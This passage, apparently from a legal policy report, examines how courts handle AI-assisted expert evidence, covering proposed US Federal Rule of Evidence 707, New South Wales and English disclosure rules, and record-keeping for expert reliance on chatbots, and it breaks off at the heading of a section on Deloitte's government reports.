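Asking the chatbot first would make selective reporting harder but might influence the expert's opinion. To avoid this, an assistant could put a neutral question to the chatbot before the expert starts and withhold the answer until the expert has written a conclusion. The expert would then disclose the answer whether or not it agreed with that conclusion. This would take little effort, and if the two disagreed, the expert would at least know where to look again.

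### Code that a model wrote

Ranson could have used a language model much more safely by asking it to write a program. His calculation multiplies the starting sum by the fund's growth in each of the 193 months:

V = 250,000 × (1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × … × (1 + r₁₉₃)

where r₁ is the return in the first month, and so on. Once Ranson had downloaded the fund's published returns, a few lines of code would have given the same figure on every computer in the courthouse. Susan Weber's lawyers could have read the code, spotted the 2004 start date and run it again from 2008.

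Arun's *AI in the Courtroom* describes a battery expert, Seth Miller, who worked roughly this way. His data file was about 30 gigabytes, far too large for Excel. ChatGPT helped him write Python code to split up the file and run his analyses on his own machine. He says he understood every line because he had to debug it, and he interpreted the results himself.

An AI-written program that others can inspect deserves more trust than Copilot's bare figure, and probably more than ChatGPT's agreement with Lehnert. Its analysis doesn't have to be flawless. According to Secretariat's *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed in Bazemore v. Friday (1986) that imperfect statistical evidence can be admissible if the analysis is scientifically valid and covers the key variables.

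Repeatable code can still be wrong. A program that leaves out dividends will run without errors and understate the result every time. Debugging mostly catches errors that stop a program or produce absurd output, so Miller's assurance is less complete than it sounds. The expert also needs to check the code against a small example worked out by hand.

### Rulings in 2026

The clearest acceptance of generative AI in 2026 came in Schulte v. LinkedIn, a dispute about handing over documents. LinkedIn used Relativity aiR, a document review product, to decide which files were relevant enough to produce. According to DLA Piper (2026), the company had disclosed that the tool made the final decisions without a set of training examples and that people checked samples of its work. On 1 July a federal court in California allowed this over the plaintiffs' objections. Baker McKenzie's *United States early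 court approval for AI document review* (2026) explains that the court found the process reasonable and proportionate, and refused to order wider disclosure about the tool unless the plaintiffs could identify a specific deficiency.

Schulte did not concern expert opinion, and the court did not have to apply Rule 702. It makes a useful contrast with Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell, in which an expert, Naomi Oreskes, also used AI to sort documents. She and a research assistant narrowed Shell's files to a subset for closer study. Her side argued that she had used only "search terms" and had already produced them, but the assistant had mentioned prompts in an earlier declaration. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) says this gave the defendants good reason to doubt her side's account. The court ordered disclosure without deciding whether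 her method was reliable, and that order is on hold.

The different treatment makes sense because Oreskes was choosing the evidence for an opinion, while LinkedIn was deciding what to hand over. LinkedIn's opponents could complain about gaps in what they received.

A harder case is pending in San Francisco, where authors are suing over the training of Mosaic's language models. The defendants say the authors' expert only prompted ChatGPT about whether a model had memorised works and simply repeated its answers, according to Mealey's *Witness’s Reliance On AI Means He Can’t Be An Expert* (2026). Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports the reply, in what appears to be the same case, that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude a specialist in such models. The hearing date is 18 December 2026, according to *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* from ChatGPT Is Eating the World. If the defendants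 have described the method correctly, the chatbot's judgments are part of the evidence, and the court can't avoid the question by setting them aside as Brown did.

### What an expert should record

Rule 702 requires the party offering an expert to show that the expert's method is reliable, though it doesn't mention AI or prescribe any particular record. The new edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for federal judges, has a section on "Judges as AI Gatekeepers", which Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) expects to give some indication of how courts will approach the subject. National Law Review's *Vetting Expert Witnesses For Generative AI Reliance Has Become Essential* suggests asking experts which app they used, when and how often they used it, what prompts and data they gave it, and whether they double-checked the results. An expert whose opinion depends on a model's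 output would need somewhat fuller records than these questions call for.

| Record | What it lets a court or opponent check |
|---|---|
| Tool, exact version, date and settings | Whether another person is testing the same system |
| Every prompt, document and data file supplied | The assumptions, and any evidence left out |
| All runs, including discarded ones | How much the answers vary, and whether the expert picked a convenient one |
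| Results on questions with known answers | How often the tool is wrong at this task |
| The expert's corrections, with reasons | Whether the expert exercised any judgment |

Saved outputs are important because the supplier may retire the model before trial. Results on questions with known answers come closest, of all these records, to the error rate that courts consider under Daubert. Ranson could have asked Copilot about several funds and periods with published returns and reported how far off its answers were. Repeating the original question would not have measured that error.

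For document sorting, the known answers can come from a person reading a random sample. Suppose a model sets aside 100,000 documents as irrelevant, and the expert reads a random 300 of them and finds nothing relevant. If 1% of the pile were relevant, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant documents would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The expert can therefore be fairly confident that less than 1% of the pile is relevant. The pile could still contain almost 1,000 relevant documents, which might not matter for a broad historical pattern but would matter a great deal if a single memo could refute the opinion.

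How much an expert records and tests should depend on how much the opinion relies on the AI tool. An expert who used AI to tidy grammar doesn't need an error rate, and Lehnert needed to record little more than his prompt, the answer and the date. For a calculation like Ranson's, building a spreadsheet would take less time than keeping a full record, and it would also have given Schopf a figure he could check.

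## Proposed Rule 707: AI output offered without an expert

Ranson could not explain Copilot's figure in Weber, and the judge held that against him. A lawyer could avoid this problem by offering the computer's answer without an expert. Since 2023 the US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges, lawyers and officials that drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, has been considering whether to write a rule for that situation, and it has drafted Rule 707.

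### A score with nobody to explain it

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a machine-learning program that compares two works of art. Suppose a painter sues a poster company for copyright infringement, and a paralegal at the painter's law firm uploads both pictures to such a program, which returns a similarity score of 91%. If an art historian relied on that score, she would have to satisfy Rule 702, and the company's lawyers could ask her what the program measures. It might be counting features that almost any two seascapes share, in which case the score would be weak evidence of copying. The paralegal can testify only to uploading the files and printing the score.

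Other evidence rules may not exclude the printout. To authenticate it, the painter needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what she says it is, which is a lower standard than Rule 702 sets for reliability. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person authenticate computer output with a written certificate instead of testifying. The rule against hearsay probably doesn't exclude the printout either. It keeps out many statements made outside court because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but a program couldn't be cross-examined even in court.

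Proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 requirements to AI output "offered without an expert witness". It would not have changed the outcome for the experts who submitted AI-drafted reports in Celsius and LeDoux, because the courts excluded their opinions under the existing Rule 702. It would matter if a party that had lost its expert then tried to offer the AI-written report by itself, with a technician's certificate attached. It would not cover a human expert who merely repeats a chatbot's answer, as the defendants allege in the Mosaic case. The judge would have to apply Rule 702 strictly enough to notice that such an expert had added nothing.

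### What the committee rewrote

The committee considered amending Rule 702 instead, but judges were still getting used to the 2023 amendment, and a passage about machines would have fit poorly in a rule about experts of every kind. In August 2025 the committee published a short separate rule for comment. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* paraphrases that version closely. By May 2026 the committee had a much longer version.

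| Subject | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Machine-generated" evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it | The same, but only for products of artificial intelligence | The old term could take in faxes, emails and plain copies of phone data |
| Reliability | A cross-reference to Rule 702(a)–(d) | The four requirements in full | Some commenters found the cross-reference unhelpful |
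| Proof | No stated need for an expert | An expert "ordinarily", other proof in exceptional circumstances | Commenters feared a route around experts |
| Notice | Discussed only in the explanatory note | Reasonable notice to the other side | The judge should settle reliability before trial |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court may judicially notice | The old exemption was vague |
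| Definition | None | Taken from a 2020 statute | The new term needed one |

Clause (a) repeats Rule 702's four requirements and applies them to the score itself. The painter would have to show, for example, that the program's method is reliable and that the program applied it reliably to these two pictures. Under the explanatory note, judges should ask whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has tested the program in similar circumstances, and whether anyone other than the developer has evaluated it. They should also ask whether the other side can get access to the system and learn how it works, and whether the system keeps records that would let someone reproduce or audit the result.

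It will be hard to prove that many AI systems use a reliable method, because nobody can fully explain how they reach a particular answer. The note attributes this to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself", which is a loose description. Training a neural network sets a very large number of numerical values, and even the developers can't easily work out from them how the network reached its answer. Under the note, courts should usually exclude an output that nobody can explain, but they can still admit it if an expert shows how the developers trained the system and validation studies establish a low error rate.

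Clause (b) caused the most argument. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, gave members three versions. The first always required an expert to show the judge that the output was reliable. The second, which members preferred, ordinarily required an expert but let the judge accept other proof, such as convincing tests, in exceptional circumstances. The third also required an expert to testify at trial, so that the jury would hear the expert cross-examined. This version would have made Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702.

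Even a very good test result can mislead a judge who has no expert to interpret it. Suppose a facial recognition program, another of the committee's examples, wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. The vendor can truthfully report an error rate of 0.01%. If the police compare one photograph with a database of a million people, they should expect about 100 false matches. If the culprit is in the database and the program finds him too, only about one match in 101 is correct. These figures are invented, and real systems usually return a short list of the most likely candidates. But a judge reading the validation study alone could easily mistake 0.01% for the chance that the defendant is the wrong man.

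The notice clause does not specify a number of days. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised on the rule from the start, wanted an exception for good cause because a defendant may not know before trial that the case will call for an expert. Clause (d) concerns judicial notice, which lets a court accept a fact that nobody could reasonably dispute. Capra gave the example of a distance from Google Maps, which courts already accept this way.

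The definition in clause (e) may cause more trouble than the committee expected. Congress wrote it two years before ChatGPT appeared, and it covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. It doesn't mention producing text or images, so a lawyer offering a chatbot's summary of a patient's medical records could argue that a summary is not a prediction, recommendation or decision. The committee refers judges to another part of the statute, about using models to formulate options for information or action, but that only partly answers the argument. The committee's separate working draft on deepfakes instead defines generative AI by the content it creates.

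The statutory definition is also broad enough to cover a good deal of ordinary software, probably including route planners. That matters less because, under the second condition in clause (a), Rule 707 would apply only if a witness giving the same answer would need to be an expert.

### Whether there is a problem to solve

The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the text as published, 27 supported it with revisions, and 27 opposed it. Some opponents thought the draft too weak to keep out bad evidence, while others thought no rule was needed, so the count doesn't show how many were content with the present law.

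The Department of Justice is the most important opponent. In June 2025 it cast the only vote against publishing the draft for comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee in May 2026 that the department would prefer no Rule 707. She said that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how lawyers present evidence. She also worried about the many tools used in court that combine AI with older technology, and she called judicial notice too subjective to protect established tools. The American Bar Association has also called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

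Rule 701 partly supports the redundancy argument. It prevents ordinary witnesses from offering opinions that depend on specialist knowledge, so the paralegal could not tell the jury that the poster was a copy. But the paralegal doesn't need to give an opinion if the printout already contains one. Rule 611 gives the judge a discretionary power, and a decision not to use it would be hard to overturn on appeal.

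The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, agreed and offered a useful distinction between copying data and analyzing it. Investigators use Cellebrite software to copy the contents of phones, and a plain copy may need no expert. But if they then use an AI tool to infer from the messages who was working with whom, the tool is doing the work of an analyst. Roth said that under current law a judge could admit such an inference through a lay witness without applying Rule 702. In a conspiracy trial, an AI inference that the defendant was the group's key contact might be the most damaging evidence.

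A defendant usually has the right to question a human analyst. In Smith v. Arizona (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not avoid that right by having one forensic expert relay another's findings. Courts have mostly refused to extend the right to a machine's own output, reasoning that a machine is not a witness. If software replaces the analyst, a defendant could therefore lose the cross-examination as well as the Rule 702 hearing.

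It is hard to establish how often this happens, because a search of published rulings would miss most of the criminal evidence. The great majority of federal defendants plead guilty, often after seeing the prosecution's evidence, and judges do not rule on evidence that nobody offers at trial.

The two sides' views also match their interests, since federal prosecutors would often have to meet the new requirements and public defenders would invoke them. The defenders have described a plausible way around Rule 702 and given some examples, but nobody has yet measured how much evidence avoids the rule this way.

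### Separate standards for machines

Testimony collected in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) also criticised the published draft, arguing that the committee should write standards for machine opinions directly rather than leave judges to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into standards for models and algorithms. BLB&G (2026), a law firm that represents investors, raised a related concern in April that a rule too similar to the existing ones might not deal with problems specific to AI. This concern has some merit. Rule 702 developed around people, whom a judge can ask about their training and their reasons. For a program, the useful questions are about its test results, its training data and whether anyone else can run it.

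Capra answered that separate standards would produce two tests for the same software. If the art program met the machine standard but not Rule 702, the painter could offer the score through her paralegal but not through an art historian, which would reward her for bringing the less informed witness. If the machine standard were stricter, she could avoid it by hiring an expert to read out the score. Keeping the requirements identical is the better choice, and the revised note contains much of the translation requested in testimony. But notes don't bind judges as a rule's text does, so a judge could still give too little attention to the questions about training data and independent testing.

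The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* says the college endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard of reliability.

### Whether the rule invites parties to drop the expert

The most serious objection is that a rule setting out how to admit AI output without an expert will encourage lawyers to try it. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative public-interest law firm, praised the committee's aims but thought the proposed text would probably bring more unreliable evidence into court. Arun imagines a fraud defendant who offers an AI-produced accounting report to contradict the government's theory. With a published list of conditions, that defendant's lawyers would know what they had to prove.

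Whether the published draft would have had this effect depends on what judges do now. If they usually admit AI output on a technician's testimony, the rule would make such evidence harder to admit, and lawyers would have less reason to drop the expert. If they usually exclude specialist conclusions offered without a specialist, a rule that sets conditions for admission might lead them to admit such evidence more readily. It is hard to say which practice is more common, because the Justice Department and the public defenders disagree about how often parties try to offer AI output without an expert.

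The redraft removes most of the financial incentive to offer AI output without an expert. The committee says in its note that the requirements will "ordinarily be impossible to meet without presenting an expert", so a party that relies on software will usually still have to pay an expert's fee.

But the redraft still gives lawyers a reason to keep an expert off the stand. The expert has to satisfy the judge, who may accept an affidavit, as Roth pointed out. The party can then show the jury the score at trial without calling the expert. The jurors would see a precise number, and the other side would have nobody to question about it. A lawyer whose expert is nervous or badly qualified might well prefer that.

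The committee acknowledges the problem and offers partial remedies. The other side can call its own expert or show that the program gives inconsistent answers, much as Schopf did when he put one question to Copilot on three computers. Both cost money, and the second requires access to the program, which a vendor may refuse. The committee also suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. Such an instruction is sensible and easy to give, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the particular score in evidence.

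Courts could also come to use the exception for unusual cases more often. One company may sell the same program to hundreds of police departments. Once a judge has accepted its validation studies in place of an expert, other departments will cite that ruling, even if their cameras or local populations differ from those in the studies. Capra expects better technology to make experts less necessary for some systems, and that may be right. The third version would still be safer for contested evidence, because someone who understands the program would have to answer questions in front of the jury. A party could offer the output without an expert if the other side agreed, as it often would for routine software. The requirement would be hardest on poorer litigants, who may hope to use AI because they can't afford an expert, but a score that nobody can explain is a poor substitute for expert testimony.

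### Where the proposal stands

On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed unanimously to keep studying the second version instead of publishing it for another round of comment. James Dever, the judge who chairs the committee above it, had suggested hearing from technical specialists and practising lawyers first. The committee planned a small conference on Rule 707 and the deepfake draft alongside its autumn meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists for 15 October in Boston. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, says the conference is meant to decide whether the rules are necessary and, if so, how to word them so they stay workable as the technology changes.

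It is not yet clear what the committee decided in Boston. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. It cites concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The quoted wording does not mean that the committee voted to abandon the rule. The committee above this one next meets on 5 January 2027.

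Any version of Rule 707 is now years away from taking effect. A new federal evidence rule must first go through public comment, two more judicial bodies, the Supreme Court and a waiting period in Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) noted in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. If the committee published a revised draft in the summer of 2027, it would take effect on 1 December 2029 on the usual timetable. Ontario may act sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee had draft rules on AI-generated evidence and expected to have the text in November.

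The delay is easier to defend in civil cases, where both sides usually have lawyers who can demand documents and hire an expert. A criminal defendant facing an AI-generated match or a map of his contacts may not have the time or money to do this. His lawyer can still ask the judge to require an expert under Rule 611. The lawyer can quote the committee's view that nobody should avoid Rule 702 by having a lay witness present the output, but the judge could disagree.

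## Court rules in Australia and England: permission or declaration

The judges in Kohls, LeDoux and Weber considered AI-assisted expert evidence after it had been submitted, and proposed Rule 707 would not apply to an expert who drafts with a chatbot. Courts in England and the Australian state of New South Wales have been looking for rules that experts can follow while they are still writing. In New South Wales, experts need the court's permission before they use generative AI to write any part of a report. In England, the Civil Justice Council has recommended letting experts use AI as long as they explain how.

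That explanation would be an AI-use statement, a passage in a report where the expert states which AI tools they used and for what. The Council calls it a declaration, but unlike the declarations in the American cases, it would not be a separate sworn document.

### Asking first in New South Wales

The rules come from Practice Note SC Gen 23, a set of instructions for everyone conducting a case in the Supreme Court of New South Wales. The court issued it on 21 November 2024, according to LSJ's *Generative AI use reducing the risks*. The court revised the note in January 2025, six days before it took effect. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) applied the same rules in that court from the day the Supreme Court's note took effect.

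A parallel note, the NSW Land and Environment Court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*, forbids using generative AI "to draft or prepare the content of an expert report", or any part of one, without permission in advance. The note's preceding paragraph suggests why, since it requires a report to state the expert's opinions and reasoning. If a model wrote the reasoning, a judge can't tell whether the expert reasoned that way.

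An expert who wants permission must tell the court what the AI would do, which program and version would do it, what privacy or confidentiality settings the program has, and what benefit the expert expects. If the judge agrees, the expert must identify in the report which parts relied on AI and attach a record of how the expert used it, including prompts and settings, unless the court orders otherwise. The expert must also attach any professional code that governs such use. Lawyers must tell experts about these requirements when instructing them, as Practice Source's *Australia* notes.

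Software that corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes speech or helps with formatting is exempt, provided it doesn't generate substantive content. The English Council later used almost the same list for its "administrative uses".

The NSW Government Gazette's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separately protects confidential material, covering documents produced on subpoena, information under a suppression order, and anything a party obtained by compulsion and may use only for that case. Nobody may put such material into a generative AI program unless the person responsible for the case is satisfied that it will stay in a controlled, confidential system and will not be used to train a model.

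New South Wales also amended its court rules, and the legal publisher By Lawyers lists the expert witness code of conduct among the amended provisions. The state's courts will not normally admit an expert's report unless the expert has acknowledged reading the code and agreed to be bound by it, so an expert who ignores the rules on AI may also be breaking a personal undertaking.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales announced a review of the note in November 2025. The Local Court, the state's lowest general court, still adopted it two months later. Under the Local Court's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, any amendment the Supreme Court makes will apply there automatically.

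### The English recommendation

The Civil Justice Council set up a working group on AI in January 2025. Its terms of reference covered lawyers' use of AI to prepare expert reports but not experts' own use, and the group asked for that to be included. By the time it published its interim report in February 2026, the group knew about the Kohls case and a survey in which a fifth of expert witnesses said they used AI.

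The Civil Justice Council proposed that the statement of truth every expert signs should require them to explain any use of AI beyond administrative uses and to name the tools. But in the preceding paragraph, the Council said it was difficult to see why experts should necessarily disclose using AI for research or to extract material from voluminous documents. Neither is on its list of administrative uses, so the proposed rule would probably have required disclosures that the Council doubted were necessary.

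The final report was published on 29 October 2026 with 15 recommendations. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026) reports that experts would have to make a specific declaration where AI has "generated or influenced the substantive content" of their report. The declaration should contain enough detail for the evidence to be "scrutinised and tested effectively by opposing parties and the court" (quoted in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026).

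This is better than the February version because it ties the amount of detail to a purpose. Naming a product isn't enough if the other side still can't tell what it did. However, the Council seems to have retreated on naming tools. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the working group's deputy chair, said the declaration might cover the method used and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose. She expected it to name the tool only "exceptionally although not always", as So reported. In February the Council had worried that naming tools in court documents might appear to shift responsibility from lawyers to software. That worry is weak for experts. A surgeon can name the laboratory that ran a blood test without appearing to make it responsible for her opinion. An opponent needs the tool's name to try the same question on the same system, and giving it takes one line.

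Ordinary witnesses would face a stricter rule: they would have to declare that no AI tool had generated or influenced the substance of their statements, because their evidence is supposed to be their own recollection in their own words. The Council considers that an expert's evidence can properly include AI-generated material if the expert identifies and explains it. New South Wales similarly forbids AI in the content of witness statements but lets experts ask permission to use it.

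Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their written arguments, which the Council wanted existing professional duties to govern. In February it had warned that AI was becoming so common in legal software that it might soon be hard to tell when a lawyer had used it. The same is true of experts' software. But judges can check a cited case more easily than a paper on surgical technique, which is a good reason to ask more of experts.

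In February the working group also asked whether the rules should let a party apply to the court for permission to use AI, and thought such a provision might help. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, reports that the final version did not recommend requiring parties to apply. English experts can already ask a court for directions under the Civil Procedure Rules, including when they plan to use AI in an unusual way.

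### Smith's advice and the existing rules

On 9 November 2026 the expert declaration was still a recommendation. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft the rule, and the Council also wanted changes to the official 2014 guidance on instructing experts.

Smith told experts at a conference that month to start disclosing their use of AI immediately. She said that when they receive instructions, they should check whether intellectual property, data protection or regulatory limits prevent them from using AI. They should then tell the solicitor how they intend to use it, even if the instructions don't mention AI. The solicitor can then object before anyone has spent money on the report, which provides much of the benefit of asking the court's permission without a hearing. But this depends on the solicitor wanting an independent report, and the solicitor who insisted on drafting an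 expert's report with AI would not have objected.

Some experts may already have a duty to disclose their use of AI. In Cornwall Council v M, the family case in which an independent social worker used Copilot for her assessments, the judge considered a rule that requires experts to account for other people's part in a report. He thought the rule could also apply to AI, according to The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026). He had no significant concern about Copilot transcribing the social worker's conversations or correcting her grammar and spelling.

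The case is also an early example of how AI-use statements can fail. The social worker did not mention AI in her first assessment. In the second, in answer to questions, she said she had used Copilot in a limited way and not for her professional analysis. She also said she had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. But later reports contained Copilot's comments on the draft, including that the new version "avoids advocacy" and was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Everyone might have accepted her explanation if she had deleted those comments.

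### The Federal Court of Australia and Victoria

The New South Wales rules do not apply in other states or in the Federal Court, which also hears cases in Sydney. The Federal Court and the Supreme Court of Victoria both issued practice notes on AI in 2026. Neither court had begun with a ban. The Victorian court's 2024 guidelines said that parties should ordinarily tell each other if they used AI, and should take particular care with documents that set out a witness's evidence or opinion. In April 2025 the Federal Court's Chief Justice, Debra Mortimer, told lawyers and litigants to use generative AI responsibly and to disclose it if a judge or registrar required them to.

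Under that earlier guidance, an expert could draft with AI in a federal case but needed permission to do so in a state court. An expert who works in both has to check which court's rules apply before using AI, which is presumably why New South Wales requires lawyers to explain the rules at the start.

### A surgeon's report under each system

Suppose a patient sues a hospital after a surgeon damaged his bile duct while removing his gallbladder. His lawyers ask another surgeon whether the injury was a known risk of a careful operation or the result of poor technique. She uses AI to look for studies of the injury, summarise 900 pages of hospital records, and make her prose easier to read.

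| Use of AI | New South Wales | England, if the recommendation becomes a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finding studies, which she then reads | Arguably no permission needed | Disclose if the search influenced her opinion |
| Summarising the records | Permission needed if the summary goes into the report, and confidentiality limits apply in any case | Disclose, with how she checked the summary |
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Exempt | Probably nothing to disclose |
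| Rewriting whole paragraphs | Permission needed | Disclose if the rewriting could affect the substance |

In New South Wales the literature search is probably the easiest of these uses to defend, because a list of papers is not content for the report. If the AI also describes what each study found and she copies the description, it has prepared content and she needs permission. In England she would have to consider whether the search influenced her. It probably did, because a tool that shows her ten studies out of 200 has helped to choose her evidence. She could deal with this by reporting her search terms and databases, as medical reviews do. The hospital's expert could then run an ordinary search to see what she missed.

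The summary of the records could do more damage. A nurse's entry on the second day might record bile in the patient's drain, a sign of a leak that the hospital acted on only on the fifth day. If the AI leaves this entry out, the surgeon will not know to look for it. Her report could then be accurate and properly referenced throughout and still miss the most important fact in the case. A useful AI-use statement would therefore identify which records she read in full and which she knew only through the summary. The hospital's lawyers could follow this up cheaply, because English civil rules let a party put written questions to the other side's expert after receiving the report.

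She would also have to consider confidentiality before uploading anything. If the patient's lawyers obtained the records by subpoena in New South Wales, the restriction applies even if she never uses the summary in her report.

Using AI to polish a report can change the opinion it gives. Suppose the expert writes that heat from an instrument "may have contributed" to the injury, and the AI shortens this to "caused". A reader would find the sentence clearer, and the claimant's case would look much stronger. A grammar checker is unlikely to do this, but software that rewrites whole paragraphs can. In New South Wales this would count as drafting. In England the Council's proposed test would catch the change only if she noticed it, in which case she would presumably restore her original words.

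In New South Wales, a patient who sues a surgeon must normally file a supporting expert report with the claim, so the expert has to finish it before any judge has the case. Under the practice note, parties raise any AI use at the first directions hearing, an early hearing at which a judge organises the case. The patient therefore seeks permission for the first report after it is written instead of in advance. If the judge refuses, the patient may have to pay for a second report.

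### Whether experts would ask

A permission rule costs money even when everybody obeys it. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI would save the surgeon six hours on the records at A$600 an hour, or A$3,600. If the application takes a lawyer on each side four hours at A$500 an hour, it costs A$4,000, and the patient is better off if the surgeon does the work by hand. Applying for permission makes sense when there are very many documents or both sides agree on the tool. In an ordinary injury claim, the rule is close to a ban in practice. *Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports*, by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, recommends "a cautious and conservative approach", which for most experts means not applying.

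The court may intend to deter experts from asking for permission to use AI. A judge who thinks experts should do their own reading and writing has no reason to mind if they decide a request isn't worth making. But drafting help benefits some experts more than others, including those who have dyslexia or write in a second language, and the exemption for grammar and spelling may not cover everything they need.

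The more serious worry is that experts will use AI without asking the court's permission. Courts cannot reliably detect this from the finished report, so the burden of the rule falls on those who obey it. It is also hard to measure how often experts ask, because judges deal with many procedural requests in brief, unpublished orders. An English expert can just as easily leave AI out of a declaration, but has less to gain by doing so. A surgeon in New South Wales who hides her AI use avoids an application, a possible refusal and the duty to attach her prompts, whereas a surgeon in England avoids only a paragraph of explanation and some questions. More experts will probably disclose their AI use when disclosure is less burdensome.

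A strong advantage of the New South Wales rule is that, after a breach, the other side needs to show only that the expert used AI to write part of the report without permission. It doesn't have to find an invented source or a wrong calculation. Josh Autenrieth, the engineer who asked ChatGPT for a report clearing 3M, might have been much easier to challenge under such a rule. If he had asked for permission, he would have had to describe his plan to a judge and then attach the prompts.

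England could require experts to disclose their prompts without also requiring a hearing. The final report's wording may already cover prompts that select evidence or ask for a conclusion, and it need not cover requests for shorter sentences.

### Whether the statements would mean anything

English experts already end their reports with standard paragraphs about their duty to the court, and many copy them from one report to the next. A declaration such as "I used AI tools to assist with this report and have checked the contents" could easily become another of these. It would be true of a surgeon who used AI only to correct her spelling, and also of one who used it instead of reading the medical records.

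In American rules on lawyers' filings, the wording determines how much lawyers must disclose about their use of AI. The Civil Justice Council quotes a local rule in the Northern District of Texas that requires a lawyer who prepares a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page. Unless the judge asks for more, the lawyer can comply without identifying any AI-generated passages. A Pennsylvania magistrate judge, José Arteaga, instead requires lawyers to name the tool, explain how they used it, certify that they verified every citation, and identify which portions contain AI-generated content, which shows an opponent where to start checking.

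Experts also have a reason to be vague about their use of AI. A detailed account gives the other side material for cross-examination, and some experiments suggest that people trust a person less after learning that they used AI. If judges treat every disclosure as embarrassing, experts will disclose as little as they can. The Cornwall judge's relaxed view of transcription and grammar checking helps because it shows experts that they can admit to ordinary uses without losing the court's confidence.

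At least the penalties for lying are severe. The February proposal would have made the requirement part of the expert's statement of truth, and an expert who signs a false one can go to prison for contempt of court. In 2019, in the case of a GP who had changed a report on a whiplash injury at a solicitor's request, the Court of Appeal said that an expert who deliberately or recklessly makes a false statement in such a report should usually go to prison. The threat of prison may deter experts from lying outright, but it doesn't apply to a statement that is vague but true.

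### What counts as influence

Lawyers complained almost immediately that they did not know when AI counts as having "influenced" evidence. Even routine preparation and research might count, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. The complaint was about ordinary witnesses, but the Council used the same words for experts.

The vagueness matters more for ordinary witnesses, who would have to declare that AI had no influence at all. A witness who asked a chatbot to put her emails in date order might not know whether she could sign the declaration. An expert who is unsure can describe what she did, and loses little by including too much, though readers may miss the one use that mattered among 15 trivial ones.

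Smith's version is wider still, because she warned experts about AI that might "directly or even indirectly generate or influence" their evidence. The surgeon may have asked a chatbot a year earlier to explain a new imaging technique, and a Google search for the hospital's address may have shown her an AI summary. January 2026 guidance from the Academy of Experts, a professional body, lists self-education among the ways an expert might use AI. An expert can't trace everything she has learned back to its source, and no court expects her to do so for textbooks or conversations with colleagues.

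The rule committee could narrow the test by asking whether the other side would check something different if it knew about the AI use. The surgeon's summary of the records easily passes, because the hospital's lawyers would want to know which pages she read. Her AI-assisted search passes if it determined which studies she considered. The year-old explanation of imaging doesn't pass if she can now defend her understanding of it.

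By the same test, both systems are too lenient on transcription. The Transparency Project describes research by JUSTICE, a legal reform charity, on software that records and transcribes social workers' meetings. The software tends to fill in gaps, and nobody keeps the original audio. If the surgeon dictates her examination of the patient and the software adds a symptom he never mentioned, that symptom enters the evidence with no need for permission in New South Wales or a declaration in England. She could prevent most of the harm by keeping the recording until the case ends.

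## Deloitte's reports to governments in Australia and Canada

Expert witnesses in England and New South Wales owe a duty to the court. Consultants who advise governments work for a client under a contract, but their advice is still expert evidence. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel* (2026), the guide Australian federal agencies follow when hiring consultants, describes it as "professional, independent, expert advice" that helps an agency decide. In 2025, outsiders found citations to nonexistent research in two reports by Deloitte, a Big Four accounting and consulting firm. One report was for Australia's employment department and the other was for a Canadian province.

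### The review of Australia's welfare penalties

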